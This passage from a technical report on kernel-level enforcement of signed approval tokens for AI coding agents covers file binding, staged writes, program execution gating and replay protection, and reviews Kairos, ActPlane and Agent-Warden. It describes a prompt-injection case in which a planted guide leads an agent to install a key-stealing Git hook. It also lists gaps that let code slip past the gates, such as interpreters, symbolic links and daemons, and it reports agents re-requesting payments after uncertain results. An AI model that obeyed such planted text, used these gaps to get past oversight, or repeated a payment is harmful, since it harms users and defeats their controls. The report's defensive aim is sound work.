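| Unpack about 188 KB of source code | 39.28 s | not measured | 0.13 s |

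These results reflect the prototype more than signatures in general. CapsuleFS was a course project. Its developers ran out of time to build the journal that would have grouped writes together, so each block waited for the previous one. They also only simulated the protected hardware meant to hold the writing key. NFS may have kept the data in memory without writing it to disk, which would make its write time look better than it was. Verifying an Ed25519 signature took well under a millisecond in the measurements reported earlier, so public-key cryptography does not inherently slow each block by 400 ms.

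Signing each block separately adds work, because the enforcement point has to verify a signature for every block. A token that covers the whole file requires only one signature check and one hash, however many writes the program makes, but the enforcement point can't decide until the file is finished.

### Binding a token to a path, an inode or a directory

The token for `settings.toml` identifies the file by its path, which the issuer can write without access to the machine's disk and a person can read. But a path can come to refer to a different file, so the enforcement point can instead convert it into the file's inode, or into the parent directory's inode and the file's name in that directory.

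| Situation | Path text | Inode | Parent directory and name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another process redirects a directory along the path | May lead to a different file | Still identifies the approved file | Still identifies the approved location |
| The file has a second name elsewhere | Matches one name | Matches every name | Matches one name |
| The file does not exist yet | Works | Nothing to identify | Works |
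| An editor replaces the file | Still matches | Matches only the old file | Still matches |

The differences follow from how Linux stores files. A name belongs to its directory, and several names can refer to one inode. Salaün notes that deleting a file therefore has a direct effect only on the directory that held its name, which is why Landlock attaches the right to remove files to directories rather than to individual files.

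Inode binding suits changes made in place but not new files. It also needs care with deleted files, since a file system may reuse their inode numbers for new ones. For creating or replacing a file, it's better to bind the token to the parent directory and name. The hooks `path_mknod` and `path_rename` already receive both, so a check there doesn't have to interpret path text.

Hard links are a problem for any binding that relies on file names. If `settings.toml` and another project's `defaults.toml` are hard links to the same file, an approved write to `settings.toml` also changes `defaults.toml`. The enforcement point can refuse to modify a file in place when it has more than one name, or it can replace the file, which leaves the other name attached to the old content.

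If the target is a symbolic link, the same token could lead to two different results. Suppose `settings.toml` is a link to `/home/ana/shared/settings.toml`. Opening it for writing normally follows the link and changes the shared file, whereas renaming a new file to `settings.toml` replaces the link and leaves the shared file alone. A supervisor can prevent this by opening the project directory once, at the start of the session, and finding each target from there with `openat2`, which has an option to refuse symbolic links. If the user wants the agent to edit the shared file, the issuer can name that file in the token.

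To create `src/config/new.toml` when `src/config` doesn't exist, the agent must first create the directory. The issuer must either approve that step separately or let the file's token authorize it too.

### A save, call by call

Many programs avoid changing a file in place, because a crash halfway through would leave it damaged. They write a complete new version under a temporary name and then rename it. `sed` does this when it edits a file in place. The sequence is roughly as follows, though details vary between programs and versions:

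| Step | Call | What happens | What the enforcement point has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `openat` on `settings.toml`, for reading | `sed` gets access to the old text | Whether the agent may read the file |
| 2 | `openat` on `sedQx81Ta`, with a creation flag | An empty file appears in the same directory | Whether the agent may create temporary files there |
| 3 | `read`, then `write` | The edited text goes into `sedQx81Ta` | Nothing new, as both files are open |
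| 4 | `fchmod`, perhaps `fchown` | The new file takes on the old one's permissions and owner | Whether these changes match the original |
| 5 | `close` | `sed` finishes with the new file | Nothing |
| 6 | `rename` from `sedQx81Ta` to `settings.toml` | The new file takes over the name in one step | Whether a token approves this content for `settings.toml` |

`sed` never opens `settings.toml` for writing, so a gate that requires a token only when a program opens that file for writing would allow the whole edit. A gate that requires a token for every file creation would block the edit at step 2, when `sed` creates its temporary file, because the file's name is random and the issuer can't put it in a token.

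A workable policy lets the agent create temporary files in the project under a fixed rule and requires the token at step 6. By then the full content exists, so the enforcement point can hash it. The enforcement point should treat this `rename` as the `file.replace` operation in the token, because it replaces `settings.toml`.

Landlock alone can't be this precise. A Landlock rule for `settings.toml` can permit writing in place, but steps 2 and 6 need the rights to create and remove files, which apply to a whole directory. With those rights, the agent could replace any file there.

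The hash check at step 6 is also vulnerable to a check-to-use race, because another process might still have the temporary file open. The supervisor can avoid this by copying the file to a place the agent can't reach, hashing the copy and moving that copy into the project.

### Staged writes

The same approach extends from one file to everything a command changes. With *staged writes*, the agent works on a private copy and its changes reach the real project only after a check. A token-based version would run as follows:

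1. The agent's programs read unchanged files from the project. When they first modify a file, the system copies it into a private area and applies the change there.
2. When the command ends, the enforcement point stops every process that could still alter the private area.
3. It lists the differences between the private area and the project, including new names, deletions and changed permissions.
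4. It looks for a fixed rule or a valid token that covers each difference. For a changed file, it hashes the final content and compares the result with the hash in the token.
5. If everything matches, it *commits* the changes by moving them into the project. Otherwise, it discards them.

The enforcement point examines only the result, so it no longer matters whether a program wrote in place, used a temporary file or changed mapped memory. The temporary file from the `sed` example doesn't appear in the comparison because `sed` has already renamed it.

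Staging also lets the issuer decide after the agent has finished a change. The agent can write new source code and run the tests in the private copy, and the issuer can then review the change and sign its hash. The user's files stay unchanged during the review, even if it takes an hour.

A long review before the commit gives the user more time to edit the same files, so the hash of the old version in the token matters more here. Linux can replace one file in a single step but not a group of files, so a crash while committing several could leave only some of them updated. A log of the old versions allows the system to finish or reverse the commit.

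Sandlock already provides most of this. Its supervisor intercepts the calls that open, delete and rename files or create directories, and redirects changes to a separate upper directory. It also intercepts directory listings and merges the two sets of files, so the agent's programs see one consistent project. Wang and Zheng also support BranchFS, a file system that captures the changes itself, so each call doesn't have to go through the supervisor. Neither method requires root. When the program exits, Sandlock can commit the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection, and a dry-run mode previews them.

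Sandlock doesn't compare the result with a hash before committing, but a developer could add a token check at that point, when the files are complete. Wang and Zheng give no timings for either method of capturing writes.

Another option is OverlayFS, a Linux file system that combines a read-only lower layer with a writable upper one. According to Salaün, a Landlock rule on one of the layers has no effect in the merged directory that the agent uses, so a designer has to write rules for that directory itself. OverlayFS also copies a file to the upper layer before its first change, so a token bound to the original inode would no longer identify the file being changed.

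### Deferred decisions in Kairos

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) uses staging because a harmful action can look legitimate until a later step. In the paper's example, an agent follows an online guide while setting up a code repository. One step is to install a *pre-commit hook*, a script that Git runs before each commit. Many projects use such scripts, so refusing all of them would break ordinary work. But an attacker wrote this guide, and when the script runs, it tries to send the user's private key to an outside server.

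Kairos runs the agent in a small virtual machine and controls what leaves it. Before any change to the project directory or any network request takes effect, a monitor outside the virtual machine chooses one of three outcomes:

δ(σ, e) ∈ {release, refuse, defer}

Here *e* is the proposed effect and σ is the record of everything that has crossed the boundary so far. The monitor refuses the effect if an explicit rule forbids it. It releases the effect if the values that determine what it does, such as its destination, come from a trusted source and the destination is allowed to receive the data. Otherwise, it defers the decision and the agent continues working in a staged copy.

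A *decision oracle* later rules on the deferred effects, using the record of what happened next as evidence. The oracle can be a person, but in the experiments it was a language model. It can release only what the policy deferred and can't overturn a refusal. Kairos treats an unreadable answer as a refusal. In the example, the monitor refuses the script's attempt to send the key, and the oracle then discards the script.

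For files, Kairos uses OverlayFS and a log of the old version of everything the agent changes. The prototype can hold only one group of changes at a time, so if a second effect needs holding, the oracle has to decide on the first group immediately. Kairos has no signed tokens, but an issuer could add them by signing the hashes of the staged files when the oracle approves a group.

Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on three sets of tasks with planted instructions. The version of AgentDojo they used has 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases. AgentDyn has 60 open-ended tasks, in which the agent discovers the steps as it works, and 560 attack cases. AutoDojo has 389 attack cases, and its attacker uses a language model to rewrite each attack over six rounds.

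| Benchmark and agent model | Successful attacks, no defence | With Kairos | Tasks completed without an attack, no defence | With Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

To measure what deferral contributed, the researchers also ran AgentDojo with a strict version that refused everything the policy would have deferred. This version stopped about as many attacks, but when there was no attack it completed only 42.7% of tasks, half as many as the full system. The policy therefore provided most of the security, and deferral and the oracle allowed the agent to complete more tasks.

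On AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, Kairos lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 55.5% to 37.1%, because later steps often depended on effects that it was still holding. Most of the successful adaptive attacks involved tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's own.

The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so these experiments did not use the staging mechanism on real files. Instead, the researchers wrote an adapter that converted each simulated tool call into an event for Kairos. The policy also specified which tools were reversible, information that a monitor of real file operations wouldn't have. The results are good evidence for deferring decisions, but they don't show whether Kairos would capture every write by a real coding agent. Each configuration ran once, and the undefended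 figures for AgentDyn and AutoDojo come from those benchmarks' publications.

The researchers measured the file mechanism separately by creating, writing, flushing to disk, reading and deleting 4 KB files in three runs of 200 cycles. Kairos added 9.62 ms per cycle, or about 1.9 ms per operation. They call this negligible next to the time a model takes to respond, which is true for a single edit. But at the same rate, a build with 100,000 file operations would take more than three minutes longer. The real delay might be smaller, because the average includes flushing to disk, which ordinary builds rarely do. Kairos also doesn't gate temporary files inside the virtual machine, so a build that keeps its intermediate files there would avoid much of the delay.

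### What staging cannot undo

Discarding a private copy restores the project but nothing outside it. If a test sends data to a server or deletes rows from a shared database, those effects remain after the enforcement point discards the copy. Sandlock can restrict network access but captures only file changes. Wang and Zheng suggest holding outgoing web requests until the commit, but they have not built this.

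Kairos does hold a request if it would change something on a server and the agent doesn't need the actual reply. The agent gets a stand-in reply instead. Kairos can't do this when the agent needs the real answer, for example to download a page, so the monitor or the oracle has to decide before the request leaves. Such a request can still carry data out in its address. Kairos doesn't hold traffic to the company that runs the agent's model, because the agent can't work without that traffic. Hempel and colleagues assume that this company does not cooperate with the attacker.

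A refusal also leaves the agent's conversation history unchanged, so the history may still record that a file exists or a request succeeded. An agent that relies on it may then build on a change that never took place. Kairos can't rewrite the history of a closed-source agent, so it sends the agent a list of the refused effects with an instruction to continue with the rest of the task.

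## Gating new processes and program execution

Linux starts a program in two steps. A running process copies itself, and the copy then replaces its own code with the new program. Only the second step brings in new code, which is whatever the chosen file contains. A token scheme has to treat the steps differently, because a single approved test run may repeat both dozens of times.

### Copying a process and replacing its program

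`fork` and the more flexible `clone` copy the calling process. `execve`, or *exec* for short, keeps the process but loads a different program into it. According to the Linux man-pages, exec preserves all process attributes except for a list of exceptions.

| | After `fork` or `clone` | After exec |
|---|---|---|
| Code and memory | The child gets a copy, or shares the parent's memory if the caller asks for that | The new program replaces them |
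| Process number | New | Unchanged |
| Open files | The child gets copies of the descriptors | They stay open unless the program marked them "close-on-exec" |
| Environment variables | Copied | Whatever the caller passes |
| Seccomp filters and Landlock rules | The child has the same ones | Unchanged |

A fork doesn't need its own token. If the enforcement point gives the child its parent's limits, the child can't do anything the parent couldn't. A fork call also doesn't specify which program the child will run, so the issuer would have little to evaluate. A faulty script could still create processes until the machine stops responding, but a cap on the number of live processes prevents this.

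An exec needs authorisation because it determines what code runs next. The token should cover the program and how the caller starts it, and should limit what the program's children may do.

According to the Linux Programmer's Manual's *EXECVE(2)*, file descriptors stay open across an exec by default, so a new program can write to a file that the shell had already opened for writing. Closing every descriptor would break ordinary commands such as `pytest -q > report.txt`, in which the shell opens the report and the test runner inherits the descriptor. The enforcement point should therefore compare the inherited descriptors with the approval and refuse the launch if the approval doesn't include all of them.

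### What identifies a launch

Suppose the test runner in the running example is pytest, a common Python testing tool, and the agent's shell runs `pytest -q`. This command leaves most details of the launch unspecified.

| Part of the launch | Value in the example | What could differ without it |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved file | `/home/ana/project/.venv/bin/pytest` | The shell could find another file called `pytest` |
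| Content hash | SHA-256 of that file and of the Python interpreter it uses | Someone could have changed either file since the approval |
| Arguments | `pytest`, `-q` | The same program can do very different things, as with `git status` and `git push` |
| Environment | A short list of permitted variables | Variables can change which libraries and modules the program loads |
| Working directory | `/home/ana/project` | pytest could find and run a different set of tests |
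| Parent | A shell in session `4f1a` | Another agent or session could use the approval |

The environment is the hardest of these to specify in advance. It often contains dozens of variables, some of which change with every session, so a hash of all of them would rarely match. A trusted launcher can instead build a small environment from an approved list and hash that. The arguments need the protection against check-to-use races described earlier.

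### Process names, process numbers and hashes

A launch token is useful only if the enforcement point can determine which program is running. In *Process Authentication for High System Assurance*, Almohri, Yao and Kafura distinguish *identification*, which describes a process, from *authentication*, in which the process proves to the kernel which application it belongs to. They argue that operating systems usually rely on identification alone.

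Process names, paths and process numbers each have weaknesses as identifiers. A process can set its own name, and, according to the Linux man-pages, exec resets it to the new file's name. A path identifies a place on the disk, and another program may have replaced the file there. The kernel assigns process numbers, so a process can't forge one, but Linux reuses numbers after processes exit. A record that outlives its process could therefore give that process's permissions to an unrelated one.

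Almohri and colleagues built a system for Linux called A2 that gives each application a secret credential:

1. A trusted registrar checks whether the application is trustworthy, using a separate analysis tool. It then generates a random 128-bit credential and appends it to the executable file, which the kernel prevents ordinary processes from reading or changing.
2. When a process starts, the kernel sends it a nonce. The process returns an authentication tag computed from the nonce, its process number and the credential.
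3. The kernel computes the tag from its own copy of the credential. If the two match, it adds the process number to a list of authenticated processes.
4. At each later system call, a monitor looks for the caller's number on the list. The kernel removes the number when the process exits.

Existing programs aren't written to answer the kernel, so in practice a helper program compares the two copies of the credential for them. A2 also doesn't let a child process inherit its parent's authenticated status. An agent scheme should likewise require an identity check for every newly launched program, though child processes should inherit their parents' limits.

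A2 slowed the compilation of PHP by 0.91% and lowered the throughput of the Apache web server by 1.65%. Process creation slowed by about 2%. Almohri and colleagues report that opening and closing a file slowed much more, by about 235%, because the monitor checks whether each attempt would access protected credentials. During these tests, they simulated authentication with one request every 60 seconds, so the results mostly reflect the time spent checking the list, not the time needed to authenticate every program in a build that starts hundreds.

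A2 provides interception and a cryptographic proof of identity, so it can show that a process is a genuine copy of Git, but not that anyone approved a `git push`. A token would have to supply that approval.

A content hash identifies a program without a secret, and it doesn't change when the file is renamed or linked to. Ona, which sells tools for controlling coding agents, says its product Veto blocks executables whose content hashes are on a deny list, and that the check and the block happen in the same kernel call. A deny list covers only the exact files that someone has listed, so it misses a new version of a listed program, which has a different hash. For tokens, an allow-list of hashes is safer because the gate blocks any program that isn't on the list.

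### Interpreters and the scripts they read

An interpreter such as Python or the shell runs code from text files. If a user runs `./check.sh`, the kernel reads the script's first line and starts the interpreter named there. If the user runs `sh check.sh`, the kernel starts `sh`, which then opens the script as an ordinary data file. An approval for `sh` alone would therefore let the agent run any shell script it can read.

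The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* (2024) describes a way to treat both cases alike. The interpreter opens the script and passes its file descriptor to `execveat`, a variant of exec, with the flag `AT_EXECVE_CHECK`. The kernel checks whether the caller could execute the file, without running it, and returns zero if so. The documentation recommends using a descriptor instead of a path so that nobody can substitute another file between the check and the use. Linux gained this flag in version 6.14, according to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/userspace-api/check_exec.rst*.

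Two settings on each process, `SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE` and `SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE`, determine what an interpreter should do with the answer. "Interactive" code includes commands a user types and code a caller passes as an argument.

| Restrict files | Deny interactive code | Expected behaviour | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Run everything | The default |
| On | Off | Run a script file only if the kernel would allow its execution | Sessions of trusted users |
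| Off | On | Run script files, refuse interactive code | Services whose scripts another mechanism verifies |
| On | On | Apply both restrictions | Services that run only trusted scripts |

None of these settings fits a coding agent perfectly. The strictest is meant for untrusted users, and an agent that may be following planted text resembles one. But agents often run commands through `bash -c`, which passes code as an argument, and the strictest setting would refuse that. The middle course is to restrict files but allow code in arguments, and have the launch token cover the argument list. With `bash -c`, that list contains the whole script, so a hash of the arguments covers the script.

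The check works only if the interpreter requests it from the kernel. An interpreter that doesn't will run any file it can read, so the gate must allow only interpreters that do. The Linux kernel documentation also calls for a policy that prevents a process from both writing a file and executing it. A coding agent does both when it writes a test and runs it. A token can allow an exception if the issuer reviews the new script and signs its hash.

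Linux has a security module that can use signatures to control which programs run. The Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)* describes rules based on a file's fixed properties, such as its origin on a verified disk or a valid signature on its contents. IPE applies these rules when a process launches a compiled program or loads executable code, including shared libraries, into memory. The policy must carry a signature from a certificate that the kernel trusts. An administrator can't replace a policy with an older version, which might restore a rule that a later version removed.

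IPE combines interception with signatures, but its signatures approve files and rules, not individual actions. If the policy trusts Git, IPE allows every Git command, in any session and at any time. The documentation recommends IPE for devices with a fixed purpose, such as a network firewall, and says it is far from ready for general-purpose computers. One reason is that Linux distributors sign their packages but usually not the individual programs inside them. IPE also can't verify code that a program generates in memory while it runs.

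In *[PATCH v3 0/2] ipe*, a set of proposed kernel changes, Huang (2025) explains that IPE also could check the interpreter but not the script it ran. The patches connect IPE to the new flag through a hook that runs when the kernel handles an exec or a check. A token scheme could use the same hook to compare a script with the hash in a token, but it would still miss scripts run by interpreters that don't request the check.

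Python adds another difficulty because `pytest` is a short script that imports many other files. A complete check would have to cover every imported module, including the tests. The issuer can sign one hash for a snapshot of the whole project, or treat the tests as unreviewed code and limit what they may do.

### One test run, launch by launch

Suppose the agent has changed some code and wants to run the tests. The issuer signs a token with the usual session, expiry and nonce, together with these fields:

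```
"args":["pytest","-q"],
"children":{"built_in":"build/","max_live":64,
            "network":"none","programs":"toolchain-v3"},
"cwd":"/home/ana/project",
"env_sha256":"E",
"interpreter_sha256":"P",
"operation":"process.exec",
"script_sha256":"S",
"target":"/home/ana/project/.venv/bin/pytest"
```

Single letters stand for hashes. The `children` field is a *bounded grant*, an approval that descendants of the test runner share. It refers to a stored list, `toolchain-v3`, that holds the hashes of permitted programs such as Git and the C compiler. It also permits programs that the run itself builds in `build/`, allows at most 64 live processes and rules out network access. The run then proceeds roughly as follows:

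| What happens | Main calls | How the gate decides |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's shell copies itself | `clone` | The copy has the shell's limits and needs no token |
| The copy becomes the test runner | `execve` on `pytest` | The launch token must match |
| Python loads the project's code and tests | `openat`, `read` | File rules apply, since no launch takes place |
| One test uses Git to find the current branch | `clone`, `execve` | Git is on the stored list |
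| Another test compiles a small C program | `clone`, `execve`, several times | The compiler, assembler and linker are on the list |
| The test starts the program it has just built | `clone`, `execve` | The grant covers programs built in `build/` |
| A test tries to start `ssh` | `clone`, `execve` | `ssh` is not on the list, so the gate refuses or consults the issuer |

The alternative is a separate token for every launch. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* reports a figure from Sysdig, a security vendor, that helps to estimate the overhead of about seven processes visible in the kernel for every action an agent logs. This is early data from the vendor's own product, without a published method or any indication of how the number varies. One logged action may start thousands of processes if it runs a large build, or none if it only reads a file.

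Deciding whether to allow the launches would take much longer than verifying their signatures. At the fastest Ed25519 speed reported earlier, verifying seven signatures would take about a third of a millisecond. Zheng and colleagues put one turn of a language model at 2 to 10 seconds, so a model that reviewed seven launches one after another would add 14 to 70 seconds to each action.

Separate tokens for child processes would also add little information. After the issuer approves a test run that compiles C code, a request to start the assembler adds almost nothing. The tests are also arbitrary code and can delete a file from within Python as easily as by launching `rm`, so the limits on files and the network provide most of the protection. Child processes should therefore inherit a bounded grant, and only a launch outside that grant should require a new token.

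The list of programs still matters where a program can use authority that the test runner lacks. Some commands send requests to a background service, which acts for them. If a test uses Docker's command-line program to start a container, Docker's service creates the new process. That process is not a descendant of the test runner and has none of its limits, so the grant must also control connections to such services.

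As with delegated tokens, a child's grant can never be wider than its parent's, and all descendants share one cap on live processes. The limits must still apply to a process after its parent exits, since tests sometimes leave a server running in the background. When the run ends, the enforcement point should stop any remaining processes.

### Rules that span several events in ActPlane

A bounded grant can't express a rule such as "run the tests before committing", because whether the commit is allowed depends on earlier events. ActPlane, the kernel-level system from the comparison with tool-call checks, was designed for this kind of rule.

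Zheng and colleagues began by studying the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for agents. They extracted 2,116 statements and classed 1,361 as policies. Only 17% of the policies concerned things that leave no trace in the operating system, such as tone or reasoning. Another 29% could be checked from a single event, and 38% required inspecting file contents. The remaining 16% depended on several events, but 81% of the projects had at least one policy of this last kind. Nearly all of these multi-event policies (95%) also required knowledge of the project or the current task, such as which command runs the tests.

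For this reason, ActPlane has an agent translate written instructions into rules. A rule for the running example might look like this:

```
rule tests-first:
  block exec "git" "commit" if AGENT
    unless after exec "pytest" exits 0
    since write "**/*.py"
  because "Python files changed since the last passing run"
```

ActPlane refuses the commit unless pytest has finished successfully since the last change to a Python file. `AGENT` is a *label*, a mark that ActPlane attaches to the agent's process. A forked child inherits its parent's labels, and a process keeps its labels through an exec. Labels also pass from a process to a file it writes, and from a file to a process that reads it. For example, ActPlane can stop a process from connecting to the internet after it has read a file of passwords. Each set of labels fits in 64 bits, so the kernel can combine two sets in one operation.

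A rule can have one of three effects. `block` refuses the operation at an LSM hook before it happens, `kill` ends the process after the operation, and `notify` sends a message and lets the operation continue. When Zheng and colleagues had an agent translate all 607 policies that ActPlane could enforce, 66% of the resulting clauses used `notify`, 29% used `block` and 5% used `kill`. A token gate needs `block` because the other two effects cannot prevent a change.

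ActPlane groups rules into *policy domains*, each covering a process and its descendants. A child domain inherits all of its parent's rules and can add more, but it can't weaken or remove the inherited ones. Code in the kernel checks each proposed addition. A helper agent can therefore have tighter limits than its parent, as it should under a bounded grant.

Because labels normally accumulate and never disappear, a long session may become over-restricted. The paper suggests starting a fresh subprocess without the inherited labels. In a token scheme, only a trusted process should be able to do this, since otherwise any process could start a child that doesn't inherit its limits.

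When ActPlane intervenes, it also gives the agent the rule's reason. A Linux system call can return only an error number, such as the one for "operation not permitted". ActPlane writes the explanation to a feedback file, and software around the model passes it on. The benefit was large in the benchmark of direct and indirect violations described at the start of this report. These are the results for 114 traces that broke a rule and 76 that complied:

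| System | Violations resolved | Compliant traces wrongly interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reviewing each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Pattern-matching rules | 38 | 28 |
| Information-flow tracking between tools | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

"Resolved" means the system caught the violation and the agent then tried to comply. ActPlane detected about three quarters of the violations with or without explanations. When the agent received an explanation, it changed course after 97.7% of detections, compared with 31.4% when it received only a generic refusal. Overall, 75.8% of outcomes were correct with ActPlane, compared with between 45.3% and 53.7% for the other four.

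This measure understates how well the version without explanations would work as a security gate, because a blocked write fails whether or not the agent understands why. With explanations, wrong interruptions also rose from 1 to 18, nearly all because the translated rules were too broad. A language model judged the outcomes, but the researchers reviewed 50 random judgements and those the judge had flagged, and agreed with all of them. A token gate should explain its refusals in the same way. If it refuses to start `ssh`, it can report that no token covers the program and that the agent may request one, so the agent can do that instead of repeating the command.

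Zheng and colleagues also tested ActPlane on 21 coding tasks from the OctoBench benchmark. Scores rose by 9.9 percentage points for following the user's request and by 9.7 for implementation and testing. They had selected these tasks from 217 because the tasks contained rules that ActPlane could enforce, so the gains would probably be smaller on the full set. On the workplace safety tasks, ActPlane intervened in 16% of the cases in which the unprotected agent had behaved safely, which is a high rate of needless interruptions for everyday use.

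The build of the Linux kernel mentioned earlier took 6.5% longer with 32 rules loaded, within ActPlane's overall range of 1.9% to 8.4%. The median times of individual calls, in microseconds, show where the delay arises:

| Call | Without ActPlane | With 32 rules | With 100 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fork` | 48.9 | 74.1 | 69.3 |
| `exec` | 248.3 | 314.9 | 317.0 |
| `open` | 0.58 | 6.92 | 13.40 |
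| `write` | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

With 32 rules, a fork followed by an exec takes about 92 microseconds longer, so seven launches would add roughly 0.6 milliseconds. Opening a file takes 12 times as long as before, which matters more in a build that opens hundreds of thousands of files.

ActPlane recognises programs by name, which has the weaknesses that Almohri and colleagues describe. A rule about `git` doesn't apply to a different program that performs the same operation, although rules about files and network connections still do. Identifying programs by content hash would be more reliable, but the hashes would have to change with every software update.

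BPFence is Galletta's system for rules about sequences of system calls. Galletta proves that the monitor it generates enforces the policy as written. Zheng and colleagues offer no comparable proof for ActPlane, but its labels can follow data through files, and its rules are easy enough for an agent to write. If a designer added signed tokens to ActPlane, a verified token could open one of its gates, so a commit would need both a passing test run and the issuer's approval.

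### Tying history to kernel objects

A system that records what a process has done, or what its token permits, has to store that information somewhere. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares two places to store it. The paper's eBPF monitor traces how an agent's influence spreads through processes and files.

One version keeps its records in a table indexed by process number. It works on older kernels but must delete each entry when the process exits, or the entry may later apply to a new process with the same number. The other version attaches the record to the kernel's object for the process or file, so the record disappears when the kernel discards the object. All threads of a process share one record.

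Agent-Warden marks the agent's process at the start and spreads the mark by four rules:

- A child inherits its parent's mark, and a process keeps its mark through an exec.
- A marked process marks any regular file it writes to. Renaming the file leaves the mark in place, because it belongs to the inode.
- A process that reads a marked file becomes marked.
- When a marked child exits, its parent becomes marked.

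Cui and colleagues tested this by having an agent start a script that wrote a file and renamed it. An unrelated monitoring script on the same machine later read the file. Langfuse, a tool that records an agent's activity from inside the application, had no record of this connection, while Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain. The researchers repeated the test 30 times for each version on two kinds of processor, and all 120 runs gave the expected result. They had designed the scenario and knew the correct answer, so the test confirms that the rules work as intended but doesn't show how much of a real agent's activity Agent-Warden would capture.

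For the overhead, they repeated a cycle of process launches, file operations and renames 1,000 times. These are the average slowdowns over 90 rounds, with standard deviations:

| Processor | Records indexed by process number | Records attached to kernel objects |
|---|---|---|
| x86-64 | 0.2% ± 1.2 | 1.1% ± 1.4 |
| ARM64 | 3.5% ± 0.4 | 3.5% ± 0.4 |

System processor time rose by 0.6% to 3.7%. Attaching records to kernel objects did not make Agent-Warden faster, so its advantage is safer clean-up.

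Agent-Warden only records operations after they succeed. It has no signed tokens and cannot refuse a call, though Cui and colleagues suggest that LSM hooks could add enforcement in future. It also doesn't cover memory-mapped files or `io_uring`, a Linux interface through which programs submit file operations in batches.

Its storage method would still suit a token gate. After checking the launch token for pytest, the enforcement point could attach the bounded grant to the kernel's object for that process and copy it at each fork. The grant would end with the process, so a later process that reused the same process ID couldn't acquire it. The rule that marks a parent when its child exits is useful for investigations but shouldn't apply to permissions, because it would pass a child's approval up to the agent.

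Records on files are less durable. The kernel may drop an inode's object from memory when memory runs short, and a restart clears all such objects, although the files remain on disk. The mark should therefore mean "the issuer approved this program", so that losing it leads to a refusal and a request for a new token. If a missing mark meant "the agent didn't write this program", the gate could treat the agent's own code as trusted after a restart.

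## Single use, expiry and revocation

After an agent has replaced `settings.toml`, it still holds the token that allowed the change and can present it again. The signature will verify each time, so a valid signature cannot show that the token is being used for the first time. The enforcement point has to record which tokens it has accepted.

### Remembering used tokens

The token for `settings.toml` contains a random nonce, and the enforcement point stores the nonce of every token it accepts so it can refuse copies. It can delete a nonce once the token has expired, because the time check will then refuse any copy. At 1,000 tokens a second, each valid for 60 seconds, it would hold about 60,000 nonces of 16 bytes, or roughly 1 MB. This relies on a clock that never runs backwards, because setting the clock back after a deletion can make an old token usable again.

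A counter takes less space, because the enforcement point stores only the highest number it has accepted and refuses any token that doesn't exceed it. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes such a counter for agents that log in to online services. If the number fails to rise, the service treats the agent's key as copied and revokes it. Parallel builds would cause false alarms because their calls often arrive out of order. Giving each process its own counter, as Rajagopalan and colleagues suggested in 2005, would avoid this. *CapSeal* (2026), a design for a broker that uses secrets on an agent's behalf, checks sequence numbers, nonces and timestamps together.

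The record of used tokens also has to survive a restart. If an enforcement point keeps nonces only in memory, a restart makes every used but unexpired token valid again. The enforcement point could refuse all tokens issued before its latest restart, but it would still not know which actions were under way when it stopped. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes a test that replayed each of 452 tokens immediately after its first use. The gate rejected them all, but the test ran within one process and did not cover restarts.

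### Reserving, executing and recording

A durable record allows the enforcement point to handle both repeated tokens and interrupted actions:

```
use(token, signature, call):
    if not matches(token, signature, call): refuse
    if not reserve(token.nonce):            refuse
    result = execute(call)
    record(token.nonce, result)
    return result
```

`matches` stands for all the earlier checks except the nonce check. `reserve` does the nonce check in a single step, as before, and also waits until the entry is on disk. `record` adds the outcome after the call.

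Suppose the machine loses power between `reserve` and `record`. After the restart, the enforcement point finds a reserved nonce with no outcome. The entry looks the same whether the power failed just before the new `settings.toml` took over the old name or just after. For a file, the content on disk usually settles the question:

| Content after the restart | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
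| Matches the new hash in the token | The replacement took effect | Record success |
| Matches the hash of the old version | The replacement did not take effect | Finish it under the same reservation, or record a failure |
| Matches neither | Something else has changed the file | Record the outcome as unknown and refer it to the issuer |

A program launch may leave no such evidence. If the token covered a script that sends an email, the machine may have no record of whether the email was sent. Running the script again could send it twice, while refusing could mean that nobody receives it. Refusing is the safer default for an action that can't be undone.

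Reserving the nonce before the call ensures that the gate admits each token at most once, but a crash after the reservation can still prevent the action from happening. Retrying after a crash is safe only if the target recognises repeated requests or the action itself is safe to repeat. Many payment services accept an *idempotency key*, a value that identifies the request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the first result without paying again. Replacing a file with fixed content is safe to repeat if nobody has edited the file in between, but appending a line is not.

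### A fresh token for the same approval

Remembering nonces does not help if the issuer signs a second token for the same action. Xu and colleagues call this *semantic replay* and give the example of a user who confirms one transfer of $500. The transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement never reaches the agent, so the agent requests the transfer again. The issuer signs a new token with a new nonce, and the user pays twice even though each token worked only once.

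One experiment tested three families of models on 282 high-risk actions, such as payments and messages, and left the outcome of each action uncertain. In 39.8% of 10,152 runs, the agent proposed an equivalent action again, which is called semantic replay. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after delegation or a restart. Every run included one of these problems, so the figures show how agents react to uncertainty and don't measure how often semantic replay occurs in ordinary use.

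Their system, CapLease, keeps one record of the approved action, the user's confirmation and the number of permitted uses, and a repeated request reuses that record. Each permitted use goes through three states:

Issued → Prepared → Committed

The move to Prepared is the reservation, and the move to Committed records a confirmed result. When CapLease prepares a use, it computes an idempotency key

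k = H(ν ‖ j ‖ tool)

where H is a hash function, ν identifies the record, *j* is the number of the use and ‖ joins the values together. After a crash, CapLease retries with the same key, so a service that honours the key will not repeat the effect.

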